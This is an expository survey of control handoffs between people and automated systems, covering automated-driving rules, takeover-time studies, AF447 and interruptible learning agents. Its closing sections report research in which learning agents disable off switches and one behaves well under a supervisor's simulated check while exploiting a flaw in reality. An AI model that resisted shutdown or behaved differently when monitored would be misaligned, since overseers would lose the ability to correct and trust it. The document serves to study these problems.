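BarrierIK's contacts were shorter and shallower than those of the cost-based version, but a guarantee would have prevented them. The barrier theorem assumes continuous control and an exact solution, whereas BarrierIK moves the arm in steps, approximates the constraints, and ignores how fast the obstacles are moving. The simulation therefore supports using BarrierIK to reduce contact, but not treating it as a verified filter.

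Ten people then used the arm in virtual reality to put three cubes in a basket. Blending without BarrierIK tended to cause more collisions than direct control, and adding BarrierIK to the blend reduced them. BarrierIK without blending led to the fewest collisions. Guler and colleagues treat these differences as trends because the study was small. The results support the filter more than the blending it was meant to make safe.

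Even a perfect filter would leave part of Trautman's problem unsolved. If the person steers left, the machine steers right and the blended command sends the robot straight toward the obstacle, a filter can stop the robot in time. But the robot may then make no progress for as long as the person and machine disagree.

### Limits that faulty assistance cannot move

Some systems adjust how much they assist based on the person's workload, trust or attention. If they measure these while the assistance is active, faulty automation can shift the limits meant to contain it. Uzun and Yildiz call this safety drift.

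Uzun and Yildiz's filter therefore takes its workload limits from a simulation of unaided flight. The simulation starts from the aircraft's actual state when the assistance is switched on, and then follows the same target. They define workload as y² + ẏ², where y is the pilot's control input and ẏ is its rate of change. The limits lie above and below the simulated pilot's workload. A fault in the automation cannot change these limits because they depend only on the simulation and the target.

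The filter must also keep the real aircraft close to the simulated one. Let e be the difference between their states. It obeys

ė = Ae + By_a,

where y_a is the assistance, and the matrices A and B describe the aircraft and pilot together. If unaided flight is stable, e dies away once the assistance stops. Uzun and Yildiz measure the size of e in a way that never grows when y_a = 0, and set a maximum for it. From that maximum they calculate how far the real workload can depart from the simulated one, and make the workload limits wide enough to allow for this. Zero assistance therefore always satisfies the conditions.

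The proof makes strong assumptions about the pilot. It models the pilot as a linear equation, with fixed gain and time constants, that responds to the difference between the desired and actual pitch. The system must also know the target the pilot is following. "Unaided" flight still includes an automatic stabiliser, and the pilot, aircraft and stabiliser together must be stable. A startled pilot who pulls much harder than the equation predicts would move the real aircraft away from the simulated one even with the assistance off. Switching the assistance off might then no longer be enough to satisfy the limits.

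Uzun and Yildiz simulated an F-16 whose pilot tracks a changing pitch angle. The table shows the change in tracking error compared with the pilot flying alone, whose typical error was 0.061 radians, or about 3.5 degrees.

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working correctly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
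| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter removed most of the harm from every fault. In the drifting case, the limits in an earlier version of the method, which were based on the actual flight, moved with the fault, while the new limits stayed fixed. But the filter restricts any large departure from unaided flight, whether helpful or harmful, so it also removes more than half of the benefit of good assistance.

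These simulations test the filter against faulty automation but not against a pilot who behaves unexpectedly, because the simulated pilot follows the same equation that the proof assumes. Testing that assumption would require putting real pilots in a flight simulator, making the automation fail while they fly, and measuring how far their control inputs depart from the equation before and after the fault.

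## Handing control from machine to person

A filter or a blend keeps the machine involved throughout, but in a handoff the machine gives up control entirely, often because it has met a situation it can't handle. Its component guarantee then no longer covers the system. The designer can still prove that, at the moment of the handoff, the machine leaves the system in a state from which the person can keep it safe.

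### What must hold when the machine stops

Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, worked out this obligation for a car that switches between two programs. They describe each program by a statement with five parts,

A : [P] α [Q] : G.

Roughly, if program α starts with P true and assumption A holds throughout, then G also holds throughout and Q is true when α finishes. The fallback program β has its own statement, with starting condition P′. The car runs α while condition C holds and switches to β when C fails.

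To prove the combination safe, an engineer has to show that P′ is true in every state where α can be interrupted. This is difficult because C has already failed at the moment of interruption. If α's guarantee relied on C, it covers everything up to that moment but not the moment itself. Eberhart and colleagues therefore require a further condition that still holds at that moment, and a proof that this condition implies P′.

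In their simplest example, a car follows another towards a target position. It continues to the target as long as the car ahead stays above a minimum speed, and otherwise it brakes to a stop. If it doesn't accelerate before braking, it avoids a collision as long as the gap is larger than

vρ + v²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L).

Here v is the car's speed, ρ its response time and b its braking rate, while v_L and b_L are the speed and maximum braking rate of the car ahead. That car may slow down at any moment, so the following car must always keep this gap, which makes the fallback's starting condition an invariant of the main program.

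If α itself guarantees C, a simpler rule applies. The interruption never happens, so nobody has to prove anything about the fallback.

In this work the fallback is another program. If a driver takes its place, ρ becomes the time the driver needs to take over. P′ must then also require that the driver is awake, in the seat and aware of surrounding traffic, and the equations of motion can't establish any of these conditions. If both cars are travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the following car brakes at 4 m/s² and the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², a response time of one second requires a gap of 118 m. A response time of ten seconds requires 443 m, and drivers don't leave gaps that long on a busy motorway. A car that might hand over control without warning therefore can't meet the obligation in ordinary traffic, so the car has to keep driving while the driver gets ready.

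### A time budget at 130 km/h

For a fixed hazard such as a closed lane, the obligation becomes a budget. The machine has to notice the hazard and issue a warning, the driver has to take over, and the car has to stop. It needs a distance of at least

v(t_detect + t_warn + t_takeover) + v²/(2b).

Suppose detection takes half a second, confirming the hazard and issuing the warning takes another half second, and the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it travels 36 m during the first two stages and 163 m while braking. The rest of the stopping distance depends on how quickly the driver responds.

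| Takeover time | Distance covered during takeover | Total distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 108 m | 307 m |
| 10 s | 361 m | 560 m |
| 25 s | 903 m | 1,102 m |

If the car's sensors can reliably recognise the obstacle at 250 m, the driver has 1.4 seconds to take over. Braking at 7 m/s² shortens the stopping distance to 93 m and gives the driver 3.3 seconds. A handoff at this speed is therefore practical for hazards that appear on a map or in a traffic report, but not for those the car first detects with its own sensors.

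### Calling for help before the task becomes impossible

Some hazards develop gradually, and a controller can watch for signs of them. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) uses synthesis, in which an algorithm constructs a controller from a specification, to decide when to call a person. The method is useful when no controller can meet the specification for every possible behaviour of its surroundings.

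Suppose a car has to change lanes before its own lane ends, and a lorry alongside can prevent this by always matching the car's speed. The lorry has a counterstrategy, a plan that defeats every controller. Most lorries won't follow it, so calling the driver whenever a lorry appears would be pointless. But if the car waits until the lane has almost ended, the driver can't respond in time.

Li, Sadigh and colleagues represent the counterstrategy as a graph whose nodes are situations and whose edges are moves. Their algorithm finds a set of edges to cut so that the surroundings can no longer force a failure. Each cut must be at least T steps before the failure, where T is the time a person needs to respond, and the algorithm picks the set with the lowest total penalty, counting each call to the operator as a penalty. Each cut edge becomes an assumption that the lorry will not make that move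 in that situation. The synthesised controller meets the specification under these assumptions, monitors them while it runs, and calls the operator when one fails. With one-second steps and T = 10, it calls the driver no later than ten seconds before the lane ends, or not at all if the lorry has pulled ahead by then. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) contrasts this approach with a shield, a kind of safety filter that acts immediately and so needs no warning time.

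The proof takes T as an input, so somebody has to supply it from experiments. The theorem covers the system only until the takeover. If the driver has only the moves the controller had, a lorry that keeps following the counterstrategy will defeat the driver too. Calling the driver helps only if the lorry isn't an adversary, or if the driver can do something the controller can't, such as catching the lorry driver's eye.

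In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) identify a further weakness in guarantees of the form "if the assumption holds, so does the property": a system can satisfy them by making the assumption false. They compare this to a football coach who promises to win provided that no player gets injured, and then injures one. Similarly, a car could fulfil the contract "if the driver takes over within ten seconds of the warning, there is no collision" by giving a warning so faint that the driver misses it. Bloem and colleagues want the system to help its surroundings satisfy the assumption where it can, and to keep pursuing the guarantee after the assumption has failed. In a handoff, this means that the car gives a warning the driver will notice and keeps driving if the driver doesn't respond.

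Synthesis can also produce advice for the period after the takeover. *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (2015) computes which inputs a person must avoid to keep the system safe, ruling out as few as possible. It leaves open how to convey the list to the person, a serious omission if they have only a few seconds to absorb it. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), the controller first gives the driver a hint and brakes only if the danger grows. Its guarantee, like those for blending, depends on a model of the driver learned from data.

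### How long drivers take

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The mean takeover times in these studies averaged 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, and ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or tablet or doing a task that took their eyes off the road. They responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

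A designer who set t_takeover to 2.7 seconds would be relying on an average of averages. Individual drivers vary more than group means do. Even if their times varied no more than the means, and followed a lognormal distribution (a common choice for response times), about 40% of takeovers would last longer than 2.7 seconds, 7% longer than five, and 0.2% longer than ten. A proof that assumes takeover within ten seconds would then not apply to about one handoff in 440. The real proportion could be much higher, since nobody has measured how often such long takeovers occur among drivers who have gone months without a warning.

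Short takeover times also call for caution because drivers given little time must act quickly, so the measurement partly reflects the deadline the experimenter chose. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control on a motorway with no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 130 km/h, the slowest would have travelled more than 900 m before taking over.

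Drivers who take over quickly can also drive badly. *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared warnings given five and seven seconds ahead. Drivers with five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse afterwards. In *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), a simulator study, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. The safe-distance formula treats the driver as fully competent once ρ has passed, so a proof that sets ρ to the time drivers take to first touch the wheel assumes more competence than they have at that point.

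Weaver and DeLucia (2022) pooled 51 experiments in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*. Drivers performed worse at takeovers when they had been doing another task, particularly one that used the same faculties as driving. The evidence that a shorter warning harms performance was weak. Extra information during the takeover had no effect, which suggests that a better display may not make up for a late handoff.

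### When the operator is wrong about the mode

All these times are measured from a warning, but sometimes the person doesn't know that a handoff has taken place or what the machine will do next. Human-factors researchers call this mode confusion. The introduction to *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, recognises that drivers may mistake these systems for fully automated driving.

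*Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses an incident from a NASA simulator study. The crew of an MD-88 airliner were climbing to 5,000 feet on autopilot. The captain had set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function that levels the aircraft off as it reaches that height.

| Event | What the autopilot does | What the captain expects |
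|---|---|---|
| Captain sets 5,000 feet | Climbs with capture armed | The aircraft will level off at 5,000 feet |
| Aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | Switches to capture mode, so capture is active and no longer armed | The same |
| Captain turns a wheel to change the climb rate | Leaves capture mode and climbs at the new rate with nothing armed | The same |
| Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Keeps climbing | Surprise |

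The captain's understanding of the autopilot was reasonable, because changing the climb rate at other times left capture armed. The change cancelled the level-off only if it was made in the short period after the autopilot had entered capture mode.

An analyst can find such a case automatically by writing two small state machines, one for the autopilot and one for what the pilot believes about it. A model checker runs them together and tests the condition "whenever the pilot expects the aircraft to level off, capture is armed or active". A simplified version with four modes, an armed flag and the pilot's expectation has at most 16 states. The third row of the table violates the condition, and the checker prints the steps that lead to it, so the analyst doesn't have to think of the sequence beforehand.

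Degani and Heymann (2002), in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, turned the comparison into a general test. They compare the machine with the operator's model of it, given what the interface displays. The model may omit internal detail as long as it never leads the operator to expect the wrong mode. Allowing such omissions makes the test practical, because pilots and drivers can't remember every state of the software.

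The weakness of this check is that analysts usually take the operator's model from manuals and training material, which the actual operator may have forgotten or never read. A successful check shows that the system won't surprise someone who believes what the manual says. The check is still worth doing, because a failure exposes a design that would surprise even a well-trained operator.

Similar confusion can arise in cars. Under the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, pressing the brake switches the system off if the driver is holding the steering wheel. Pressing it with both hands off the wheel is not on the list of driver inputs that may switch the system off. A driver with a hand resting on the wheel might tap the brake and then let go of the wheel, expecting the car to keep steering. If the driver misses the signal that the system is off, neither the driver nor the system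 is steering.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with two copilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. One of the copilots took the controls.

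The same fault also changed how the aircraft responded to him. In normal operation, the A330's flight computers limit the angle of attack so that the aircraft won't stall even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. This protection is a safety filter with final authority. Without reliable airspeed readings, the computers switched to alternate law, a mode that has a stall warning but no stall protection.

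The copilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The BEA found that the crew never understood they were in a stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The aircraft was in steady, level flight at the handoff, and the crew could have stayed out of danger by holding its pitch and thrust. This satisfied the physical part of the handoff obligation but not the human part. The BEA reported that neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height.

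Blocked probes caused the autopilot to disconnect and the stall protection to fail. They also disrupted the pilots' instruments, which made a large pilot error more likely. A designer who multiplied the small probabilities of these three events as if they were independent would have underestimated the risk of a stall. Anyone verifying a handoff therefore needs to check how the fault that triggers it affects the person's equipment and information.

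The display showed the change of mode, and one copilot read part of the message aloud. The stall warning later became misleading. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed rose and the warning came back.

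### The rules for automated driving

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake on motorways at up to 130 km/h while the driver does something else. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it, and GlobalAutoRegs' document register for the regulation lists proposals for further supplements in 2025.

When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. It must intensify the demand within four seconds. If the driver hasn't taken over, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². This manoeuvre may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the demand, except after a severe failure. For a hazard known in advance, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the hazard without the driver's help. At 130 km/h that means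 at least 524 m before the hazard, which is 361 m for the ten seconds plus 163 m for braking.

The system must give the driver at least ten seconds to take over, but the safety argument doesn't assume that the driver will respond in that time. If an obstacle appears too close for gentle braking, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself. In most situations, then, the regulation doesn't rely on the driver responding in time, which looks very doubtful given the driving studies.

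The car also checks some aspects of the driver's condition before the handover. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and must have shown at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or head movements, within the last 30 seconds. When these signs stop, the car gives a warning for up to 15 seconds before the transition demand. A driver who falls asleep just after the last sign can therefore go 55 seconds before the stopping manoeuvre begins, and the car covers about 2 km in that time. When the demand comes, the car's own screens must stop showing films or games, but this doesn't affect a phone in the driver's hand. None of these checks establishes that the driver has understood the traffic.

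After a severe failure, safety again depends on an assumption about the driver. The regulation allows for the system being unable to meet its requirements in that case, and requires only that it aim to enable a safe transition to the driver. As on flight 447, the system is most likely to hand over control when it is least able to prepare the person taking over.

Few carmakers had brought such systems to market by early 2025. Honda leased 100 equipped cars in Japan from 2021, Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024 with a system limited to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz later raised its limit to 95 km/h. A car that drives at that speed for ten seconds and then brakes gently to a stop covers about 351 m, a third less than at 130 km/h.

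In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved global rules for automated driving in general, including vehicles without driver controls (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come as two parallel texts, a technical regulation that countries such as the United States can write into their own law and UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July, the parties have six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

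According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the automotive security company AUTOCRYPT, the new rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user" to resume control on request from features that don't. The system must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If the user doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft technical regulation by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers must instead monitor their vehicles in use and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. For handoffs, this could be better than setting one number for all manufacturers, because a manufacturer that relies on a takeover time has to defend it,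 but it could be worse if the authorities accept an average from a simulator as evidence.

### Stopping without the driver

The simplest way to discharge the handoff obligation is to design the machine so that the proof doesn't depend on the driver taking over, even though the driver still may. At 130 km/h, a car that needs half a second to detect an obstacle and then brakes at 4 m/s² stops within 181 m. That is inside the 250 m sensor range assumed earlier, whereas even a three-second takeover needed 307 m.

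But the machine's stopping manoeuvre must satisfy the same rule as any other fallback. The car must be in a state from which the manoeuvre is safe, with working brakes and enough information about its surroundings. Eberhart and colleagues proved this for a car that crosses several lanes to stop at a chosen point on the shoulder. The car reaches that point if the surrounding vehicles keep a constant speed. If they don't, it switches to a simpler program that gives up the chosen point but still avoids collisions.

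That second guarantee assumes that nobody hits the car from behind. A car that stops itself replaces an assumption about its own driver with one about other drivers, who had no warning and may be distracted. The assumption is fairly safe on a wide shoulder and much less safe in a motorway lane at night. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to choose the least risky stopping place it can reach, but that may be the lane it is already in.

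A machine can also misjudge whether it is safe to stop or move out of the way. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, but then tried to pull over because its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and it dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise acknowledged in a recall notice that the taxi should have stayed where it was. A human driver would very probably have known that someone was under the car.

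For road vehicles, the argument still favours a machine that can stop without help. Engineers can test and formally verify the stopping manoeuvre before anyone travels in the car, and the evidence on takeover times gives no bound that is both short enough to be useful and true of nearly all drivers. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. The closest alternative is to hold its pitch and thrust until the crew are ready, which would have kept flight 447 in the air while its airspeed readings were wrong.

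## Returning control to the machine after an intervention

Most interventions end with control returning to the machine, and the component guarantee then applies again only if the proof's starting condition holds. The physical state has to lie in the verified set. If the controller has a memory, its contents are also part of the starting condition, because they may change how the controller responds to the same situation. If the machine learns while in use, the intervention may have changed the rule it follows, in which case the proof no longer describes the current controller. An engineer needs to check the physical state, the memory and the learned rule separately.

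### The physical state

The emergency brake can check its physical state by computing its margin h when the driver lets go. If the controller acts every tenth of a second, its first command may come a tenth of a second later, so at 25 m/s the margin must be at least 2.5 m. If the car keeps accelerating at 3 m/s² until then, the margin must be at least 3.6 m.

A car that fails this check can't recover by braking, because even full braking only keeps h constant. Once an override has made h negative, it becomes positive again only if the obstacle moves, the car steers around it, or the brakes are better than the model assumed. The brake should still take over, because braking reduces the impact speed, but no theorem guarantees that the car will stop in time. The car should log the failed check so that investigators know which collisions the proof covered.

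A system that the driver switches on for convenience can refuse to take back control, because the driver can keep driving. With the braking rates assumed earlier, Eberhart and colleagues' following car needs a gap of 118 m at 130 km/h if it responds within a second. A driver who tries to engage the system 80 m behind the car ahead should therefore have to drop back first.

### When the machine's memory no longer fits

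The brake's rule uses only the current distance and speed, so it has no memory to check. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) makes a similar point about a robot that an operator has stopped and driven elsewhere by remote control. If the robot has finished learning, the sudden change of position does no harm, because the robot needs only its present state to choose its next action. This reasoning requires sensors that reveal the whole state, since a machine that sees only part of its surroundings has to remember the rest.

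*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tests how overrides affect such a machine. The simulated drone flies at a constant 1.5 m/s in a square 20 m wide and controls only how sharply it turns. It has to reach a destination without hitting any of ten slower aircraft, whose headings change at random. It receives positions for at most the three nearest aircraft within 8 m, and these are refreshed every 0.2 to 0.6 seconds and sometimes missing. It sees its destination for half a second, then loses sight of it for four seconds.

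The controller is a recurrent policy, a neural network that carries a set of numbers from each step to the next as its memory. Conrad and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A network without memory succeeded in only about 10% of flights, even with just three other aircraft.

To find out what the memory contained, the researchers fitted linear formulas that estimate quantities such as the drone's position from the stored numbers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the estimates scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the current position and 0.72 for the distance to the nearest aircraft. Estimates of the same quantities a second earlier were almost as accurate.

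In the main test, a scripted supervisor took control of the drone 10 or 14 seconds into the flight and kept it for one or two seconds. Some supervisors steered sensibly, another flew straight on, as a drone might after losing its radio link, and a hostile one steered towards other aircraft. During the override, the network continued to output turns that the drone didn't make and to update its memory with observations from the path the supervisor chose.

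Conrad and colleagues flew each scenario twice with the same starting conditions and random seed, once with the override and once without. They left out pairs in which a drone collided during the override or within 1.5 seconds of the handback, to avoid counting crashes the supervisor had caused. The results therefore exclude most failures that a physical check would catch.

After an override, the formulas recovered less information from the memory, especially information about the past, which new observations can't replace. In the quarter of flights where the memory had deteriorated least, 39% of drones failed after an override when their uninterrupted twins succeeded, compared with 54% in the quarter where it had deteriorated most. The association remained after Conrad and colleagues accounted for how far the override had displaced the drone.

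A transplant experiment gives better evidence that the memory itself does harm. At handback, the interrupted drone's memory was copied into its twin, which was still on its original course, and collisions rose by 4.6%. The twin's physical state was exactly what it would have been without any override, so a physical check would have found nothing wrong.

When Conrad and colleagues gave both drones identical observations, the difference between their memories faded much faster than it did in actual flight. They attribute the slower fading in flight to a feedback loop in which an altered memory leads to a different turn, which changes what the drone observes and so alters its memory again.

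Long overrides did more damage than several short ones, even when the short ones added up to more time.

| Overrides in one flight | Total time overridden | Missions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 0.5 s | 2 s | about 30% |
| Two of 1 s | 2 s | 37% |
| Three of 1 s | 3 s | about 35% |
| One of 2 s | 2 s | 48% |

Clearing the memory at handback led to more collisions because it also discarded information that was still useful. Two other simple remedies, freezing and hiding the observations during the override, didn't reliably help.

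Conrad and colleagues then redesigned the network in three ways. Each version also receives the turn the network proposed one step earlier and a flag showing whether a supervisor replaced it. The dual-feature version joins this information to the observations and stores both in one memory. The dual-memory version stores this information in a separate memory and combines the two memories only when choosing a turn. The gated version uses this information to strengthen, weaken or shift each feature of the observations before it reaches the memory. All the networks, including the standard one, were trained with overrides.

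Collisions after handback fell from 15% of pairs to between 4% and 6%. Conrad and colleagues report that the strongest design had 74% fewer collisions after an interruption and 69% fewer lost missions. Performance without overrides did not get worse. The reduction in lost missions also appeared in two less regular tests.

| Type of override | Missions lost, standard network | Missions lost, redesigned networks |
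|---|---|---|
| Scheduled in advance | 23% | 7–14% |
| More likely the closer another aircraft came | 47% | 24–38% |
| Chosen by a human operator | 65% | 21–25% |

When the supervisor always took over once another aircraft came within 2 m, the dual-feature version lost about 24% of missions. The dual-memory version lost about 47%, hardly better than the standard network. These overrides could last up to six seconds, three times the longest in training.

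The study used a flat, simplified simulation, and one person supplied all the human overrides, 40 flights for each design. Conrad and colleagues say that further training runs would make the results more robust. The study is good evidence that overrides can damage a recurrent policy's memory and that telling the network about them helps. The 74% compares two simulated collision rates, so it doesn't predict how often a real drone would crash.

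The redesigned networks have no component guarantee either. A proof about a recurrent policy would have to treat the memory as part of the state, so the verified set would contain pairs of physical state and memory. A designer could clear the memory at every handback to give the proof a known starting point, but this drone would then collide more often. Where possible, it is better to put a safety filter after the network. If the filter needs only current measurements and they are accurate, a bad memory can send the drone the wrong way but can't make it collide.

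### What the machine learns from an override

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that learns by reinforcement. It can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or go out to fetch a box for a reward of 1. It rains on half of its trips outside, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing for those trips. The designer wants it to go outside, but the shutdowns give it a reason to stay in.

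Suppose that a trip outside takes two steps and that a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its value. Staying inside is worth 0.6. Going outside would be worth 0.9 if nobody intervened, but with interventions the reward the robot actually receives is worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A robot that maximises the reward it receives therefore stays inside. If it could disable its shutdown switch for a penalty of 0.1, going outside would be worth 0.8, so it would disable the switch and go.

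Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, comes to a different answer. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s, and after each step moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount, 0.9 in the example. The maximum is over all actions available in s′, regardless of which one the robot then carries out. The best action outside is to fetch the box, which has value 1, and a shutdown doesn't change that value. The estimate for going outside is therefore 0.9, higher than for staying inside (0.6) or disabling the switch first (0.8).

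Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, even if that action is a forced shutdown. Its estimate for going outside is 0.45, so the robot learns to stay in. Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa by having the update use an action drawn from the robot's own policy, even when a person has forced a different one.

The result for Q-learning holds only if the software records the shutdown as an action that the robot took outside. If the software records it as something that happened to the robot, like the rain, Q-learning also arrives at 0.45.

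Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions cause no lasting bias, meaning that in the long run its own policy becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions, when both start from the situations the interrupted learner actually reaches. They proved that Q-learning has this property if the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, rewards are bounded, and learning rates shrink at a suitable speed. The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while its own choices settle on the actions with the highest estimated values.

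The need to try everything conflicts with the purpose of an emergency stop. If a person always stops the robot at the edge of a cliff, it never learns what the other actions there are worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot ignore some requests, with a probability that falls towards zero. Under one schedule that satisfies the theorem, the robot ignores a fraction c/log t of requests at step t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, it still ignores about 7% of them after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this fraction but slows exploration. The theorem also holds only in the limit of endless learning, so it guarantees nothing about a robot after any particular number of steps.

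*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to other interventions. The usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, assumes that the action the learner chooses takes effect. The paper's modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the learner's policy is π. It can describe a driver's override, a safety filter or a damaged motor.

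Q-learning provably converges to the values for the environment without the intervention, however the intervention changes the agent's actions, if the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Ordinary random exploration doesn't ensure this, because the intervention can replace the random actions too. A safety filter that always blocks a particular action violates the condition.

Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward take the intervention into account and sometimes learn to defeat it. In one experiment, a supervisor first ran the learner's policy in a simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited a flaw in the task there. One such method learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor caught it every time. It earned less reward,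 but the supervisor could see the flaw.

Two further tests show why ignoring interventions can be unsafe. In the first, the learner could disable an off switch. Q-learning correctly left the switch alone, but the reward-maximising method disabled it. In the second, a bottle of whisky lay on the learner's path. Drinking it brought a small reward but caused many of the learner's later choices to be replaced with random actions. The reward-maximising method avoided the whisky, but Q-learning drank it because it ignored those replacements just as it ignored the off switch.

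The emergency brake would have a similar problem if it learned to ignore overrides, because it would have no incentive to start braking early enough to leave room for them. A designer who wants the learner to ignore the off switch but plan for drivers' overrides has to record use of the switch as a change to the learner's action and an override as an event in the world.

Riedl and Harrison suggested hiding the interruption from the learner. While an operator moves the robot, its software receives simulated sensor readings and continues to earn simulated reward. At handback, a copy of the software with learning switched off controls the robot until it reaches a state with the highest reward observed so far. Learning then resumes on the real robot. This prevents the robot from learning from the reward it loses on the way back. If the policy is recurrent, however, its memory at handback would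 reflect the simulation instead of the robot's surroundings.

### When people step in

Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning assumes, for simplicity, that the chance of an interruption depends only on the current state. People don't seem to intervene that way, but Orseau and Armstrong say that most of their results don't need this restriction.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot as it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs contained about 200,000 steps, of which people controlled roughly 40,000. A separately trained expert program rated the robot's actions about as good just before people took over as at other times. The difference was that the robot had stopped making progress over a period before the takeovers. An override that depends on recent history doesn't fit the function P_A, which takes only the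 current state and the policy as inputs.

The corrections also scored worse than both the expert program and people's own demonstrations of the task. Sometimes the person was following a different plan, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. A robot that copies every correction may therefore learn mistakes, or mix two methods that work only separately.

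Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give the robot a bonus for steps under human control, which encourages it to explore similar actions. This creates the opposite risk to the one in the warehouse, because a bonus that raised the estimated value of earlier states would teach the robot to repeat the errors that caused people to step in. To prevent this, they keep a second set of value estimates without the bonus and use it to value future states. The method raised success rates by 10 to 50% over competing methods in simulation and on real robots.

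Eight participants are too few to establish how people intervene in general, but the finding is a reason to test handbacks with overrides that begin when the machine is stuck. Conrad and colleagues scheduled overrides at fixed times, whatever the drone was doing. Their human operator's overrides led to many more lost missions than the scheduled ones.

### Proofs that an agent accepts correction

Safe interruptibility concerns what a machine learns from interventions. A more ambitious aim is to prove that an AI agent is corrigible, meaning that it will let people correct it or shut it down. An earlier approach, the off-switch game, relies on the agent being unsure of its objective, so that it can treat a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that continuing would have been bad. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this result weakens if the person decides irrationally or the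 agent is overconfident.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent that is rewarded directly for deference. In the basic model, the agent can act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. Its reward is a weighted sum of scores for waiting, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights ensure that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait.

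Suppose the task score lies between −10 and 10, and the weights are 73 for waiting, 42 for truth, 41 for reversibility and 1 for the task. The score for waiting is 1 if the agent waits and −1 if it doesn't, so acting at once lowers its total by 146 points. Acting at once can add at most 84 points for truth, 41 for reversibility and 20 for the task, a total of 145, so waiting always scores at least one point higher.

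Nayebi proved that every agent that maximises this reward waits for approval, leaves the switch working and sends only true messages, however irrational the person is. As with the verified copilot, though, safety depends on the person. The proof that the person benefits assumes that they switch the agent off whenever their information suggests that stopping is better, which Nayebi calls vigilance. It also assumes that immediate shutdown does no harm on average.

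An agent that always waits for approval suits decisions that can be delayed, which rules out emergency braking.

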